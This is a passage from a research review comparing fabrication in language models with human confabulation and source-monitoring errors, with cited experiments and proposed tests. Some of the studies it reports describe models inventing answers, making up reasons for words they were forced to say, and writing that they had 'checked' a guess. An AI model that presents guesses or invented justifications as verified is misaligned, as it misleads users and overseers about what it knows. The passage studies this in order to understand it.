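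This reversal reflects the models' tendency to guess one source more than their ability to distinguish the two. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3% of the given words and 38.5% of their own. The average is 57%, not far above chance, so most of the models could barely tell the sources apart and tended to answer that a word had come from outside. One version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback evened out the two figures but left the average at 57%. Only Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish the sources well without feedback.

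The poor results may also have a technical cause. The researchers kept the default context length of the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would no longer have been in the model's input, and it could only have guessed.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence, asked what word came to mind and forced them to reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added the model's internal pattern for the word to its processing of the earlier sentence. The model then claimed more often that it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Adding the pattern after the forced reply did not have this effect.

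The model therefore seems to judge whether a word was its own partly from internal states that came before the word. This is the best evidence that the mechanisms are alike, because people also use traces of their own mental effort to judge where a memory came from. But the evidence comes only from single words and an artificial intervention.

In *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues applied a similar method to models that accept images. They added the pattern for a concept to Gemma 3 27B's internal states while it processed a plain gray image, then asked what it saw and whether anyone had inserted a "thought". At moderate strength, the model named the concept as an inserted thought in 35% of trials and reported seeing it in 23%. At double that strength, it reported seeing the concept in 51%. When the researchers inserted concepts where the model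 processes the image, 87% of its captions for real photographs mentioned an object that wasn't there.

The source monitoring framework predicts a similar effect of vividness in people. However, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Reports of seeing the concept rose from 23% to 65% when the prompt left out a sentence explaining that thoughts are separate from the image. Only one of the six models could reliably identify inserted concepts, and ordinary reasoning may not produce such strong patterns.

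None of these experiments tests whether a claim in a reasoning trace came from training or from a guess, which is the distinction that matters most for fabrication. Researchers could ask a model to label each claim as recalled or guessed, then compare the labels with the results of a separate test of which facts it has stored.

### Clinical ideas of confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. Some researchers prefer the word to "hallucination" because, as *Confabulation* (2024) explains, it doesn't imply that a model has sensory experiences. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) proposes several alternative terms, including "source amnesia" for a case in which Llama 2 cited a paper that doesn't exist. But amnesia implies that the model once knew its source, and the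 paper's examples don't test whether it did.

In 1987, Michael Kopelman drew a clinical distinction between spontaneous confabulation, which is confident and elaborate, and provoked confabulation, a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. *The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, turned this distinction into three measurements of a model's response: how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, how much it elaborates, and how far its stated confidence differs from its actual confidence.

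The paper applied these measures to 200 responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to TriviaQA questions. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, answered 17% correctly and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it declined 69% of questions and answered 3% correctly. The weights were the same in both conditions, so reasoning changed how often the model answered. But this very small model had been trained to reason, so it may behave oddly with reasoning off. It also naturally writes more with reasoning on, so greater elaboration need not indicate confabulation.

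In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed sorting wrong answers by whether rephrasing the question ever produces the right one. If it does, they call the error a semantic illusion, like the one that occurs when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark and often answer "two", even if they know it was Noah. If no rephrasing produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

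When two small models received only instructions to answer, 36% of the questions they got wrong counted as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. After an instruction inviting "I don't know" was added, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. This suggests that many fabrications depend on pressure to answer. But a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model expresses uncertainty under even one of the conditions tested, so the drop doesn't show that the model would reliably decline to answer.

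One lucky guess can also lead the test to misclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. On a typical question in that category, the models answered only 13% to 17% of the rephrasings correctly. The test is a useful but rough check for stored knowledge, and it doesn't show that models and patients confabulate for the same reasons.

### A closer match than imagination inflation

Forced confabulation, in which an interviewer presses witnesses to describe things that never happened, is a better comparison for model fabrication than imagination inflation. The witness and the model are both asked a question they can't answer and produce an answer anyway, whereas participants in imagination experiments usually have no question to answer. A model writing that it has "checked" its guess is also roughly like the interviewer confirming the witness's invented answer.

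The comparison is weaker for whether inventions last. A week later, witnesses remembered what they had made up as fact. A model's weights don't change while it answers, so its invention can't affect a new conversation unless someone copies the text over or trains the model on it. Within the same conversation, the model still has its whole trace, including every "maybe", so it would have to disregard that record to mistake a guess for fact, whereas people forget that they were guessing.

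Pressure to answer, like the training incentive to guess, isn't specific to long reasoning. It helps explain why models fabricate, but it is a weaker explanation of why some fabricate more when they reason for longer.

The subject matter also differs. Most tests of models use general knowledge, while imagination inflation concerns events from a person's own life, and models have no personal past. For general knowledge questions, such as the date of an award, the illusory truth effect is probably a better human comparison.

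*Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation* (Šardi and Repovš, 2025) proposes giving people and models parallel tasks that test long-term knowledge. This would allow a more direct comparison, but the paper reports no results.

### Experiments that could test the analogy

There are two simpler alternatives to the analogy with human memory. Long text may impair recall regardless of its content, or the model may just copy an answer already in its context. Four experiments could distinguish between these possibilities.

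| Experiment | Prediction if the analogy is right | Prediction of a simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add invented detail to a guess, keeping length fixed | More false answers and fewer abstentions | No change, if only length matters |
| Replace the trace with equally long filler | Fewer false answers | Just as many, if only length matters |
| Label claims in the trace as guesses | Fewer false answers | Little change, if the model just copies |
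| Ask again with the full trace, only the answer, or neither | The full trace makes the model stick to its answer most | The answer alone works as well, if the model just copies |

No published study appears to have run any of these experiments in full. For the first, researchers could write two reasoning traces for a wrong guess about an award, equal in length and in how often they mention the guess. One would add an invented ceremony and press release, while the other would only restate the question and the guess in different words. If the number of mentions differed, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of detail from that of repetition.

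The second needs only different scoring, because Gekhman and colleagues compared filler with real traces without separating false answers from abstentions.

The nearest test of source labels is by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then checked whether the model reached the right answer. His measure of the difference is

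$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. A model that corrected 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%, so where an error appears clearly matters. But the user and assistant labels show who wrote a claim, not whether it was a guess. The models also began a new reply when the error was in the user's message, which may have made correction easier.

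Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, not to anything like memory. Typical examples in ordinary training sets contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while those in two of the sets used for reasoning models contain between 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The effect was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in the user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to notice many of the others, and source labels can't supply that knowledge.

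The fourth experiment has a partial precedent in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Models received advice about a question they had already answered, then answered it again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised their confidence in it. This shows that seeing an earlier answer can make a model more likely to keep it, even without elaboration. To find out whether elaboration adds to this effect, researchers would need a third condition in which the model also sees the reasoning behind its first answer.
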